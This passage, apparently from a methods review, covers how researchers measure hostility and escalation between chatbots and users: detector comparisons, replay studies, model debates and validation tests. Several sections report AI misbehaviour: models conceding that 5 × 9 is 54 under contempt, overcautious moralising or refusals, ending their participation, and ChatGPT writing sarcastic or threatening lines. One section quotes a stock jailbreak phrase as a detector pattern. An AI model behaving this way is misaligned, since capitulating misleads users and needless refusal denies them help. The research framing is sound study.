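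Even a clear fall in exit probability could come from mixing different conversations. Suppose half of all runs have a constant exit probability of 80% and the other half a constant 20%. The overall exit probability is 50% after the first exchange. Most of the 80% runs then end, leaving mainly 20% runs, so the overall figure drops to 32% and then 24% even though no single run has become harder to leave.

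Researchers can add the logarithm of the run's length to the regression, along with a separate baseline for each conversation. This works only if many conversations contain several runs, and short chats rarely do. Researchers should also separately analyse runs that begin in a conversation's first exchange, because their true length is unknown. A user who opens with an insult may already have been arguing in another chat.

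An experiment gives a clearer answer for the assistant. The researcher randomly assigns each conversation one, three or six hostile exchanges and ends every conversation with the same civil message. If the assistant's reply is negative more often after six hostile exchanges than after one, the longer run caused the difference. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the long runs came from conversations that were more hostile to begin with.

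Couples researchers have used more flexible models to study how long moods last. In *Using Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models to Disentangle Affect Processes*, Griffin and Li (2016) studied 30 married couples who discussed their disagreements for 12 minutes. The partners then watched the video separately and rated their own feelings, and software recorded the ratings every second. An ordinary hidden Markov model assumes that the chance of leaving a hidden state stays the same however long the state has lasted. Griffin and Li used a *semi-Markov* model, in which each state has its own distribution of durations.

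The couples fell into five groups, including two with very satisfied partners. One of the two stayed almost entirely positive. The other covered the whole range from positive to negative, and the model reproduced its sequences much less accurately than those of the unhappiest group, which stayed negative. Happy couples can seemingly be quite negative during an argument as long as they don't stay negative. But each group had only three to ten couples, and marital satisfaction was one of the measures used to define the groups.

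Griffin and Li's model isn't suitable for testing whether negativity becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, because it gives durations a Poisson distribution, under which leaving a state becomes more likely over time. A chatbot researcher would need a distribution that lets the probability of leaving rise or fall, such as the discrete Weibull, and much longer conversations than most logs contain.

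### Influence functions and thresholds

Gottman and the mathematical biologist James Murray used scores rather than categories. Gottman's laboratory converted each six seconds of talk into a number by adding up weighted codes: +4 for humour, −1 for anger or sadness, and −4 for contempt. The weights reflected how well each code predicted divorce, so a finding that the scores predict divorce would be impressive only if it came from new couples.

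The model predicts each partner's next score from three parts:

next score = baseline + inertia × own last score + influence of partner's last score

Inertia represents persistence in the model. The model's last part is the *influence function*, a curve showing how far each possible score from one partner moves the other. It needn't be a straight line, so mild irritation might have no effect while contempt has a large one.

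A bend in the curve can trap a conversation in hostility. In an invented chat, both parties have a baseline of 0 and an inertia of 0.5, so each keeps half its last score. Each then adds 1 point if the other's last score was above −2, or subtracts 2 points if it was −2 or lower. If both start out pleasant, they settle at +2, since half of 2, plus 1, is 2. If both start out hostile, they settle at −4, since half of −4, minus 2, is −4. Both are *steady states*, meaning the scores stay there unless something disturbs them.

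The same insult can cause a brief dip or a lasting fight, depending on the assistant's score beforehand. Suppose the user suddenly sends an insult scored −3. If the assistant was at +2, it replies at −1, which isn't low enough to provoke the user, who moves to −0.5. Both then return towards +2. If the assistant was already at −2, it replies at −3, the user moves to −3.5, and both sink towards −4.

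The fight isn't strictly absorbing, because if the user makes a joke that scores 0, the assistant rises to −1 and both recover. The trap also disappears if the assistant never reacts to hostility and so always gets the extra point. The assistant then stays near +2, and the user gradually calms down.

Gottman's group estimated these curves in stages. They first estimated baseline and inertia from moments when the partner's score was zero, then fitted the influence function to what remained. Statisticians have since proposed *threshold autoregressive models*, which split the data by whether the partner's last score was above or below a threshold and fit a separate regression to each side. A program tries many thresholds and keeps the one that fits best. Researchers can then check whether the threshold model predicts better than a straight line or a model with no influence from the partner.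 This check is important because a flexible curve will show some apparent influence even when fitted to random data.

Either approach needs much longer sequences than most chats provide. Researchers would have to use long conversations between models, or pool many chats and make the doubtful assumption that all users have the same threshold.

### Stable styles in debates between models

Longer conversations between models can settle into stable patterns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favour and the other against. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired different models. The study converted each turn into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together, and subtracted the average embedding for the topic.

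In self-play, the models started close together and moved towards separate regions, even without assigned sides. Repeated runs ended in similar places. The study calls these regions "attractor-like", by analogy with the states a physical system tends to move towards.

The study measured how distinct the regions were with a basin separation score. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final turns and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final turns. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The study treats scores above one as evidence of separation, but the formula can't give a score below one, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both sets. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the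 eight reported scores are lower. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

When different models debated, their endings were on average 23.6% closer together than their self-play endings. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it does in self-play) to 1 (it moved all the way to its partner's self-play ending), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Some of this movement could appear even if the models did not influence each other. If a model's self-play ending is unusual, the model's typical ending and its partner's will tend to lie in the same direction from it, so an ordinary ending looks like a move towards the partner. Comparing one self-play run with another would show how large this effect is. More direct evidence of influence is that Claude Haiku often commented on the debate itself, and its partners did so more than they had in self-play.

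A stable style in embedding space does not establish a negative absorbing state, because embeddings reflect wording and subject as well as tone. An assistant that writes in the same clipped style to everyone could stay in one region while its hostility came and went. Two models trading insults could move between regions as the targets of their insults changed. A stable state can also be friendly. The study cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

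The study scored negativity separately, using a language model as judge. Grok 4.1 was the most negative in self-play, averaging about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an average doesn't show whether the negativity came in long runs or scattered remarks, and the instruction to take opposing sides may have produced some of the negativity. The debates also stopped at turn 20, so a model that had settled into one style by then might have changed style by turn 40.

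A researcher could test whether models get stuck in hostility by coding each turn for hostility and intervening once two models have become hostile. The researcher replaces one turn with a civil message and lets the models continue. For comparison, the researcher inserts an equally civil message into calm conversations on the same topics. If the hostile pairs return to hostility much more often than the calm pairs become hostile, something in the earlier conversation is making them hostile again.

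## What turn-by-turn studies of chatbots show that toxicity scores miss

A *toxicity score* is an automatic rating of how abusive or harmful a message is. The classifier that produces it usually processes one message at a time. It can detect an insult, a slur or a threat from the wording, but the wording alone often doesn't show who the target is, and never shows whether the other party was hostile first or which turn the message answers.

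Harsh words and hostility don't always occur together. In August 2026, people noticed ChatGPT swearing unusually often, in one case while listing the sliced green onions in a recipe, according to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* likened the new style to "someone matching the tone of an informal conversation". A classifier that reacts to swear words would rate that recipe as more toxic than "I only used what you typed", although only the second blames the user. If a user swears cheerfully and ChatGPT replies in kind, the scores could look like a negative reciprocity cycle.

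Averaging the scores would also make the scattered and clustered spreadsheet conversations look the same. Researchers can avoid this by recording which turn and speaker each score belongs to. Zeng and colleagues did this with existing moderation labels and found patterns that an average would have hidden.

### Two detectors that flag different messages

Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over the user turns in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. One was OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose labels for harassment and hate come with the dataset. The other was their own lexicon, a list of word patterns meant to catch hostility or pressure towards the assistant, such as "you're useless" or "ignore all previous instructions".

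Their totals give this table:

| | Moderation flags harassment or hate | Moderation doesn't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicon flags the turn | 3,240 | 28,515 | 31,755 |
| Lexicon doesn't | 13,244 | 1,453,474 | 1,466,718 |
| Total | 16,484 | 1,481,989 | 1,498,473 |

The detectors agree on 97% of turns, but kappa is only 0.12.

The detectors disagree mainly because they measure different things. A jailbreak attempt may contain no toxic words, so the moderation classifier doesn't flag it. A request for a racist joke is toxic but isn't an attack on the assistant, and such requests dominate the turns that only the moderation classifier flagged. Even among the checked turns that both detectors flagged, only 35% were hostile toward the assistant. Most of the others were erotica and role-play full of swearing.

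The lexicon has its own errors. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check a sample of flags from each category:

| Category | User turns flagged | Checked flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 12% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 17% |
| Sexual coercion | 0.45% | 73% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.43% | 82% |
| Insults | 0.09% | 30% |
| Threats | 0.02% | 49% |
| Identity hate | 0.01% | 1% |
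| False claims of authority | 0.002% | 39% |

Many of the false "demands" were ordinary classification requests that matched the lexicon because they contained "yes or no". The lexicon detects jailbreaks much more reliably than anger because jailbreaks use distinctive stock phrases.

At least one of the two detectors flagged 4.96% of user turns when all moderation categories were counted. Zeng and colleagues then counted only the lexicon flags and the harassment and hate labels, which together covered 3.00% of turns. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.90%. About half of the lexicon's correct flags were for coercion or requests for forbidden content, so the rate of insults and contempt is even lower.

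The detectors also miss cases. One of the researchers read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, all involving role-play or pressure for forbidden content, not insults. Twenty-nine turns from one part of the data can't show that this share holds across the collection, but if it did, the detectors would have missed far more turns than they caught.

### Jailbreaks come first and swearing builds up

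Zeng and colleagues conclude from the timing of flagged messages that some users arrive with a prepared jailbreak, while others grow frustrated as the conversation goes on. Jailbreaks, demands and false claims of authority fall from 1.14% of first turns to 0.53% of second turns, then rise only to 0.74% by the twelfth. Profanity, insults, threats and identity hate rise from 0.84% of first turns to 1.25% by the twelfth. An overall toxicity rate would combine the two kinds of user.

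The rate of profanity, insults, threats and hate also rose in the fixed group of long conversations described earlier, from 0.53% at turn 2 to 1.25% at turn 12, so calm users leaving can't explain the increase.

It is less certain whether insults build up. Profanity flags cover about seven times as many turns as flags for insults, threats and hate combined, and only 12% of the profanity flags that Claude checked were correct. If role-play becomes cruder in long conversations, flags would increase even if nobody became angrier with the assistant. Plotting insults and threats without profanity would be a better test, but there are so few of them that the estimates for late turns would be imprecise.

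### Why apologies go with both more hostility and less

The odds ratio for user hostility after an assistant's apology falls from 1.94 to 1.56 when the regression controls for refusals, hedging, reply length, position in the conversation and total conversation length. The odds ratio is 2.19 when hostility is measured with the moderation labels.

Much of this association reflects persistence in users' behavior. A user whose previous turn matched the lexicon had about 27 times the odds of matching it again, and chatbots often apologize when insulted. Adding the user's previous turn to the regression lowers the odds ratio to 1.25 with the lexicon and 1.64 with the moderation labels. On the log scale, about half of the association remains with the lexicon and a little under two-thirds with the moderation labels.

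Some of what remains may still be persistence. The lexicon misses users who are annoyed but haven't yet sworn, so the regression treats them as calm. The regression also has no separate baseline for each conversation and no term for failed answers, so the pooling bias and shared causes described earlier could still affect the estimate.

Many of these "apologies" are also not attempts to make amends. The patterns include "I'm sorry", which assistants often use to begin a refusal. Of the genuine apologies that Claude identified in a sample, 57% came with a refusal or no real answer. A user who meets a refusal may simply try another jailbreak, which the lexicon counts as hostility. This can't be the whole explanation, because the odds ratio was still 1.52 in conversations with no jailbreak flag and 1.62 after replies that weren't refusals. (Neither of these checks controlled for the user's earlier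 hostility.)

An invented example shows how apologies can go with more hostility within each model even though, as noted earlier, models that apologise more receive less:

| | Model that rarely fails | Model that often fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies that contain an apology | 20% | 5% |
| Users hostile after an apology | 1.6% | 4% |
| Users hostile after any other reply | 0.8% | 2% |
| Users hostile after any reply | 0.96% | 2.1% |

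Within each model, hostility is twice as common after an apology. But the more apologetic model also gives better answers, so its users are less hostile overall. Comparing only the models' averages would suggest that apologies calm users down.

Zeng and colleagues explain the reversal in a similar way. Training a model on human preferences tends to make it both more polite and more useful, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that such models attract calmer users and also frustrate users less. The evidence that they attract calmer users is weak. If apologetic models did so, hostility should already be lower in the first turn, but its correlation with the apology rate is only 0.05. That makes it more plausible that these models give users less to complain about, although a comparison of 24 models can't prove it.

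To find out whether apologies provoke people, a researcher would have to give users the same failed answer, randomly including or omitting an apology, and then code their next turns. Zeng and colleagues also call for an experiment. Meanwhile, they recommend that an assistant that has just deflected with an apology improve its answer instead of apologising again.

The study measures only the user's hostility. It labels assistant turns as apologies, refusals or hedges, but has no label for insults or belittling remarks, so it can't show whether the assistant responds to hostility with hostility. The dataset includes moderation labels for assistant turns, which researchers could use to look for openly abusive replies, but those labels would probably miss sarcasm and lecturing.

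### Replaying parking disputes to ChatGPT

The study that comes closest to measuring an assistant's negative reciprocity is *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), by Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University. They took transcripts of five arguments over parking, which bystanders or participants had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each step they gave ChatGPT the human conversation so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by a particular speaker. They then scored its replies and the original human ones with the same formula:

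score = 2 × impolite formulas + impolite words + personal address + scaled length

An impolite formula is a stock pattern for giving offence, such as "you should be ashamed". A remark aimed at "you" gets one more point for personal address. The length term is the number of standard deviations by which the turn is longer or shorter than average. Without the length term, "idiot" scores 3 because it is both a formula and an impolite word, "fucking idiot" scores 4, and "you fucking idiot" scores 5.

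In one dispute, a man tells a driver that she is going the wrong way and that he will have her arrested if she touches him with her car. The threat counts as one formula (2 points), the word "you" adds 1, and the length of 20 words adds 1.9, for a total of 4.9. Later, he refuses to stop filming by saying only "No", which scores −1.3.

The length term can produce odd rankings. A polite 20-word explanation would score 1.9 for its length, while "Idiot!" would score 1.7 (3 minus 1.3). This may matter little in a car park, where people tend to be brief, but it would make the formula unsuitable for an assistant that writes several paragraphs.

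Tantucci and Culpeper coded ChatGPT's replies themselves, so they knew what the study was testing. They agreed well on a random fifth of the data, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for counts (1 is perfect) and a kappa of 0.74 for categories such as sarcasm.

ChatGPT's replies were less impolite than the human ones, averaging about 1.0 points compared with 1.6, and contained about a third as many impolite words. But 27% of ChatGPT's replies were indirectly impolite, compared with 9% of human turns. After one driver threatened violence, the human replied with an obscenity, while ChatGPT replied, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

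That reply might well get a low toxicity score if the score is based on wording. The study's formula also leaves out sarcasm, which the coders recorded separately, so ChatGPT's average is lower partly because the formula counts only the kind of rudeness ChatGPT used less. Sarcasm isn't necessarily milder than direct rudeness. Tantucci and Culpeper cite earlier work by Culpeper in which people tended to judge indirect impoliteness as more impolite, other things being equal.

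### Did ChatGPT answer in kind?

Publicity for the study made stronger claims, which the experiment doesn't support. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge" and that the memory of a conversation had overruled ChatGPT's moral values.

The people in the disputes were not talking to ChatGPT. The prompt asked it what a particular person would plausibly say, and a furious motorist would plausibly be rude. Tantucci and Culpeper stress that they asked it to respond to each turn and not to reproduce the human conversation, but its insults still show only that it would write abuse when asked what someone in a dispute would say. They don't show that it would abuse a user who insulted it. A direct test would send the same insults to the assistant as messages and ask only for its reply.

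The study's claim that ChatGPT is ruder than people has the same weakness. In one dispute, ChatGPT predicted that a woman joining in would say "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." She actually said "Excuse me" and asked a man to move. ChatGPT guessed badly about a stranger, which is weak evidence of how it treats people who speak to it.

The claim that ChatGPT matched the impoliteness of the turns it followed rests on finding no clear difference between its reciprocity and people's. The estimated difference was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.65. That interval includes 0.53, the size of the difference in overall impoliteness that the study treats as a real finding, so the data are compatible with both equal reciprocity and a substantial difference. An average gap of zero between replies and the turns before them wouldn't prove matching either, because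 mild replies to insults could cancel out harsh replies to civil remarks.

Tantucci and Culpeper also report that ChatGPT became more impolite as the disputes went on, by 0.08 points per turn, or about one point every 12 turns. The main text gives the interval for this estimate as 0.1 to 0.14, which can't be right because it excludes 0.08. The correct interval, in the appendix, is 0.01 to 0.14. It still suggests a rise, but the rise could be as slow as one point in 100 turns.

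The people in such disputes also tend to get ruder over time. A model that reacted to each turn in the same way would get ruder too, even if nothing built up from earlier turns. The regression used only turn number and a varying baseline. Adding the impoliteness of the preceding human turn would help separate the two explanations.

As evidence of a spiral, the paper prints four of ChatGPT's lines in sequence, the last a threat to key a car. According to the procedure it describes, ChatGPT wrote each line in reply to a human turn, not to the line printed above it, although together the lines read like an argument between a driver and a passer-by. The human turns were fixed, as in any replay, so ChatGPT's replies could not change them and no cycle could form.

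In *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model tested was GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since made its models more reliable in long conversations. That is a good reason not to apply the results to current versions of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how those versions would do on the same test.

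### Who backs down in debates between models

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, August 2026) reports on 3,110 debates in Bangla between five lower-cost models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each debate started from one of 53 derogatory expressions and ran for 16 turns. Escalation averaged 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 5, and all but 0.48% of the debates eventually calmed down.

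A small group of debates escalated far more than the low average suggests. At least four of the expressions led to the maximum rating of 5 in every pairing of models. Debates that started from these expressions make up about 8% of the total but account for more than a third of all the escalation points. They often consisted of repeated moralising or refusals, and they contained no new slurs. The models introduced new slurs mainly in debates that started from milder slang and had low escalation ratings. Counting abusive words would therefore pick out different debates from the ones the annotators thought had escalated. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully check whether annotators agreed on the escalation ratings.

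The model cast as the aggressor de-escalated in 86.69% of debates, and its opponent, cast as the victim, did so in 12.83%. Habib and colleagues conclude that training compels an accused model to concede, while a model in the victim's role is free to prolong the dispute.

The two percentages and the 0.48% of unresolved debates add up to 100%, so they divide the debates by which side de-escalated rather than separately measuring each side's willingness to do so. If the count credits whichever side backs down first, a model that backs down at its first opportunity leaves its opponent no conflict to resolve.

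Speaking order could produce the whole difference, because the aggressor opens the debate and so has the first chance to de-escalate. Suppose both models have the same 85% chance of de-escalating whenever they speak. The aggressor would de-escalate on its first turn in 85% of debates, and would be the first to de-escalate in 87% once later turns are included. Its opponent would be first in the other 13%. These percentages almost exactly match the reported figures.

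It is also unclear whether the models had these roles at all. According to the main text, the opening frames one model as the aggressor. According to an appendix, each model was told that the other had directed the insult at it, which would make both victims. The prompt printed in another appendix, translated from Bangla, only tells the model that it is an outspoken, strong-willed debater and asks for its view.

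Randomising who speaks first would separate the effect of role from the effect of speaking order, and a transition table for each role would show how each side responds to hostility. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) comes closer to this approach by analysing reciprocity separately for cooperative and competitive moves, both in disputes between models and in disputes between people.

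### How 2026 models behave under sustained hostility

Tests of newer models suggest that their replies to abuse differ in ways that a toxicity score would hardly register. The scripts that Guey and colleagues used begin with a neutral request and move through frustration and a first insult to sustained abuse at turn 5. In July 2026, these were the results for the final replies:

| Model | Flatly ended its participation | Did some work on the task | Objected to the user's tone |
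| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 17% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 92% | 75% |

A typical ending from Gemini was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." It contains no insult, so its toxicity score would probably be about as low as that of a Grok reply that fixed the user's code. But whether the chatbot leaves or helps matters a great deal to the user, and may affect what the user says next.

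None of the 1,152 replies at the first three turns flatly ended the model's participation, although the user's first insult comes at turn 3. Four of 384 did so at turn 4, and 62 of 384 at turn 5. A test that stopped at the first insult would have found no difference between the models on this measure. But the insults also get worse with each turn, so the design can't separate the effect of a long history of abuse from that of the latest message. Sending the final message at the start of a new conversation would help separate the two effects.

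An announced ending isn't always final. The script continued in the four conversations where the model announced an ending at turn 4, and the model flatly ended its participation again at turn 5 in only one of them.

Guey and colleagues didn't code whether a model insulted the user back, so their study gives no rate for the behaviour closest to negative reciprocity. A rubric in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) would help to measure it, because it separates replies in which the model collapses into distress from those in which it lashes out, for example by mocking the user or snapping "do it yourself then". Calmly correcting the work or setting a boundary counts as neither, and a slightly curt reply gets a weaker label. Applying this rubric to every reply in a scripted series would show whether hostile replies become more common as the abuse continues.

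An assistant can also respond to hostility by giving in. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 38 models in four-turn scenes of social pressure. In one, a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and turns contemptuous. In others, a user begs for a backdated doctor's note or wants applause for quitting a job to day-trade. Across all the scenes, the oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

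A model that backs down and agrees that 5 × 9 is 54 gets an excellent toxicity score, but according to coercion theory it has rewarded the user's contempt. The combined figures don't show how often contempt got a model to back down, because only some of the scenes involve it.

The same study found that models from different developers held firm in different ways. Anthropic's models more often named the user's feeling, warned of the consequences and offered an alternative. Google's cited their own nature or rules at three times the average rate. OpenAI's gave fewer warnings and named feelings less often. Researchers could code these types of reply separately and test whether hostile users calm down after each type.

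Developers' system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, contain some related results. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses than Sonnet 4.6. These are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies, which overlap with the lecturing code proposed earlier. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's emotional tone in deployment and audits as neutral to mildly positive. Both are overall results, so neither can show reciprocity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests with simulated adversarial users, but lists them under mental health.

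### How often users are hostile now

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, which gives more recent figures than those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, also classified the user's tone in each conversation. The tone was rude in 0.9% of conversations, blunt in 81.5%, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. The similarity between the 0.9% and Zeng and colleagues' corrected rate means little, because the 0.9% is a share of conversations and their rate is a share of turns. The large blunt category also supports coding terse commands as neutral, since coding them as negative would class the user as negative in most conversations.

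According to news reports in November 2026, a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot (Cawley, 2026, *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*). This is consistent with a rudeness rate near 1% of conversations, because someone with a 1% chance of being rude in each conversation has about a one-in-three chance of having been rude at least once after 40 conversations.

The findings behind that headline may also bear on how assistants respond to hostility. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news story, reports that researchers analysed 8 million messages between volunteers and Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT, and that aggressive outbursts got worse results than calm clarifications. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports that complaints containing profanity were less likely to get the problem fixed. If hostility makes answers worse, and worse answers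 make users angrier, a cycle could develop even if the assistant is never rude. But people probably swear most at problems that are hard to fix, so the comparison needs to account for task difficulty. A fairer test would be to send the model the same complaint with and without the profanity.

### What toxicity scores still do better

Toxicity scores take much less work to produce. Zeng and colleagues could compare 1.5 million user turns because a moderation classifier had already labelled every message. The same classifier rated the users of every model, so differences between detectors couldn't distort the comparison. Tantucci and Culpeper recorded seven features of each turn by hand and covered five disputes. Guey and colleagues automated their coding, but still needed 6,720 judgements from three language models for 2,240 replies.

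Toxicity scores also work on conversations too short for sequential analysis. A classifier can flag an abusive message in a conversation with only one exchange, as most English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are.

The biggest advantage of toxicity scores is that they can detect a single severe message. If an assistant threatens a user or encourages self-harm, the developer needs to know immediately, regardless of what came before or whether it happens again. A transition table gives such a message no special weight. With three codes, a death threat and "Can you even read?" each count as one negative turn, and a threat in the last turn of a conversation has no following turn to pair it with.

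Even for single messages, the scores depend on how well the model understands the language. Habib and colleagues asked their five models, all general chatbots rather than dedicated toxicity classifiers, to rate 100 derogatory Bangla expressions from 1 to 5. The models gave a 5 to one vulgar idiom that native speakers rated 1. They gave an average of only 3 to a graphic threat that native speakers rated 5, and a quarter of their answers didn't mark it as offensive at all. Developers who rely on automatic scores to catch threats should test them on threats written by native speakers of each language their users write in.

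## Validating an escalation measure

Coders can agree on every turn, and a regression can allow for persistence and drift, yet the resulting score may still fail to pick out the conversations in which the two parties make each other worse. Checking whether it succeeds is called *validation*. The measure needs at least two parts, reciprocity in each direction and the rise in intensity over the conversation, because either can occur without the other. These are the main tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

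| Test | Result that counts against the measure |
| --- | --- |
| Known cases | Merely rude conversations score as high as escalating ones, or shuffled ones score above zero |
| Human judgement | Readers' ratings follow the amount of rudeness, and the measure adds nothing |
| Causal test | The measure shows reciprocity, but making the user's turn civil doesn't change the replies |
| Prediction | On new conversations, the measure forecasts no better than average toxicity and length |
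| Transfer | The measure works for one model or language and fails for the next |

### Known cases

The easiest test uses scripted conversations with an obvious correct ranking. All the hostile scripts should have the same share of negative turns, so that an average would be the same for all of them.

| Script | Negative turns | Correct reciprocity | Correct rise in intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
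| Calm | None | Can't be computed | Zero |
| Merely rude: both snap at random moments | 40% | About zero | About zero |
| Bickering: each snaps back, always mildly | 40% | Positive | About zero |
| Escalating: each snaps back more harshly | 40% | Positive | Positive |

Thirty escalating scripts and 30 merely rude ones can be paired in 900 ways. A score that ranks the escalating script higher in 855 of those pairs is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scripts need to be long, perhaps 20 exchanges, or chance will dominate each script's reciprocity estimate. Someone who hasn't read the coding scheme should write the scripts. Otherwise they will contain only the kinds of hostility that the scheme already detects.

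Shuffled conversations should show no reciprocity and no rise in intensity, on average over many shuffles. Shuffling the codes tests only the statistics, while shuffling the turns and recoding them also tests the coders, because any reciprocity found among randomly ordered turns must come from how the coders read those turns. But the shuffled text will make little sense, so a coder who does badly on it may still do well on real conversations.

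### Human judgement

Readers who haven't seen the codes can rate whole conversations on how rude they were overall and, separately, on how much each party made the other's behavior worse. The escalation measure should match the second rating better than average negativity does.

An ordinary correlation can make a poor measure look good. Suppose the readers' ratings on the second question correlate at 0.5 with the measure and at 0.6 with average negativity, and that the measure and average negativity correlate at 0.7 with each other. The correlation that remains after allowing for average negativity is:

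(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)] ≈ 0.14

With 100 conversations, 0.14 is indistinguishable from zero. The measure would have told the researcher almost nothing beyond how rude the conversations were.

A poor result can also come from the readers' ratings. If the average ratings from two halves of the panel correlate at only 0.4, nobody can expect the measure to match them closely. Readers may also judge the whole conversation by its ending, so it makes sense to hide the final exchange from some of them and see whether their ratings differ from the others'.

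### Rerunning the model from one point

The strongest test for the assistant's half of the cycle is the replay described at the start, which swaps the user's insult for a civil message with the same content. For example, "You useless thing, the total is still wrong" becomes "The total is still wrong". Replacing it with "Thanks, could you check the total?" would also remove the information that the answer was still wrong.

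At each starting point, the effect of hostility is the share of negative replies after the hostile version minus the share after the neutral one. The overall estimate is the average of these effects, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of starting points. Here is an invented example with 100 replies to each version:

| Starting point | Negative after hostile version | Negative after neutral version | Effect, in percentage points |
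| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet formula | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Cake recipe | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Train times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failing code | 31 | 6 | 25 |
| Cover letter | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The average effect is 8 points. The standard deviation of the five effects is 10.2, so the standard error is 10.2 / √5, or about 4.6. With only five starting points, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 21. A researcher who treated the 1,000 replies as independent would get an interval from 5 to 11 and wrongly conclude that the effect was well established. More replies from these five points would barely narrow the interval, but fifty starting points with the same spread would narrow it to about 5 to 11.

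The researcher can then compare the rerun result with the measure. If a logistic model fitted to logs predicts a 15-point difference at those fifty starting points, and the reruns show an 8-point difference, the model's estimate probably includes the effect of something other than reciprocity, such as failing tasks. The measure should also rank several chatbots in the same order as the reruns do.

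A placebo test checks the procedure itself. The researcher replaces the hostile message with a second neutral wording and repeats the comparison, which should give an effect near zero. If it doesn't, wording alone changes the replies and may explain some of the apparent effect of hostility. As before, coders should first judge each reply without seeing the message it answers, although a reply such as "I understand you're frustrated" will reveal which message that was.

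### Why the user's half is harder

Researchers can't return a person to the same point in a conversation, so they have to compare different people or use simulated ones. A simulated user can be rerun as often as an assistant, but the result shows how the simulator reacts. Deng and colleagues' simulated users became angry on a schedule, and even a simulator without one may be too patient or too theatrical compared with a real person facing a deadline. Before trusting a simulator, a researcher would have to run the same experiment on a smaller group of people and check that the effect is similar.

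Researchers could randomly give some people a curt reply and others a civil one with the same content. Deliberately provoking people requires an ethics review and their consent, and people who have agreed to a study of annoying chatbots may take the annoyance less seriously. Researchers can hide the exact purpose and explain it afterwards, but participants still know someone is watching.

A gentler design removes hostility instead of adding it. Whenever the assistant drafts a defensive or sarcastic reply, a program randomly sends either the draft or a civil version, with equal probability. Nobody gets a worse reply than they would have without the study, though participants should still consent. If 10% of users are hostile after the original drafts and 5% after the civil versions, the study needs about 430 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in a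 thousand of the assistant's replies is negative, it would have to write about 860,000 replies to reach that sample size.

The analysis should keep all users in their randomly assigned groups and count leaving the conversation as an outcome, since curt replies may drive away the angriest users.

### Forecasting what happens next

A measure of escalation should help to forecast abandonment, complaints, later hostility or failed tasks. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) has a good design for testing this kind of forecast. Zhang, Chang and colleagues took discussions between Wikipedia editors that began civilly, and paired each one that later contained a personal attack with one from the same page that stayed civil. They then tried to predict which of the two would contain the attack, using only the opening comment and the first reply. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) compares newer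 forecasting models on a common benchmark and measures how well they revise a forecast as the discussion continues.

A chatbot version could pair conversations that have the same model, a similar task and a civil opening. The forecast should use only the first few exchanges, say three, to predict an outcome that occurs later, because a measure computed from the whole conversation would include information about the ending.

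To be useful for forecasting, the sequence measure has to improve on predictions made from simpler measures. The researcher fits one model with the conversation's average toxicity and length so far and whether the latest turn was negative, then a second model that adds the sequence measure. After fitting both on some users' conversations, the researcher freezes the coefficients and tests the models once on other users' conversations. If the second model predicts no better than the first, the sequence measure has failed as a forecasting tool. It could still correctly describe how the parties react to each other, because some cycles may have no lasting consequences.

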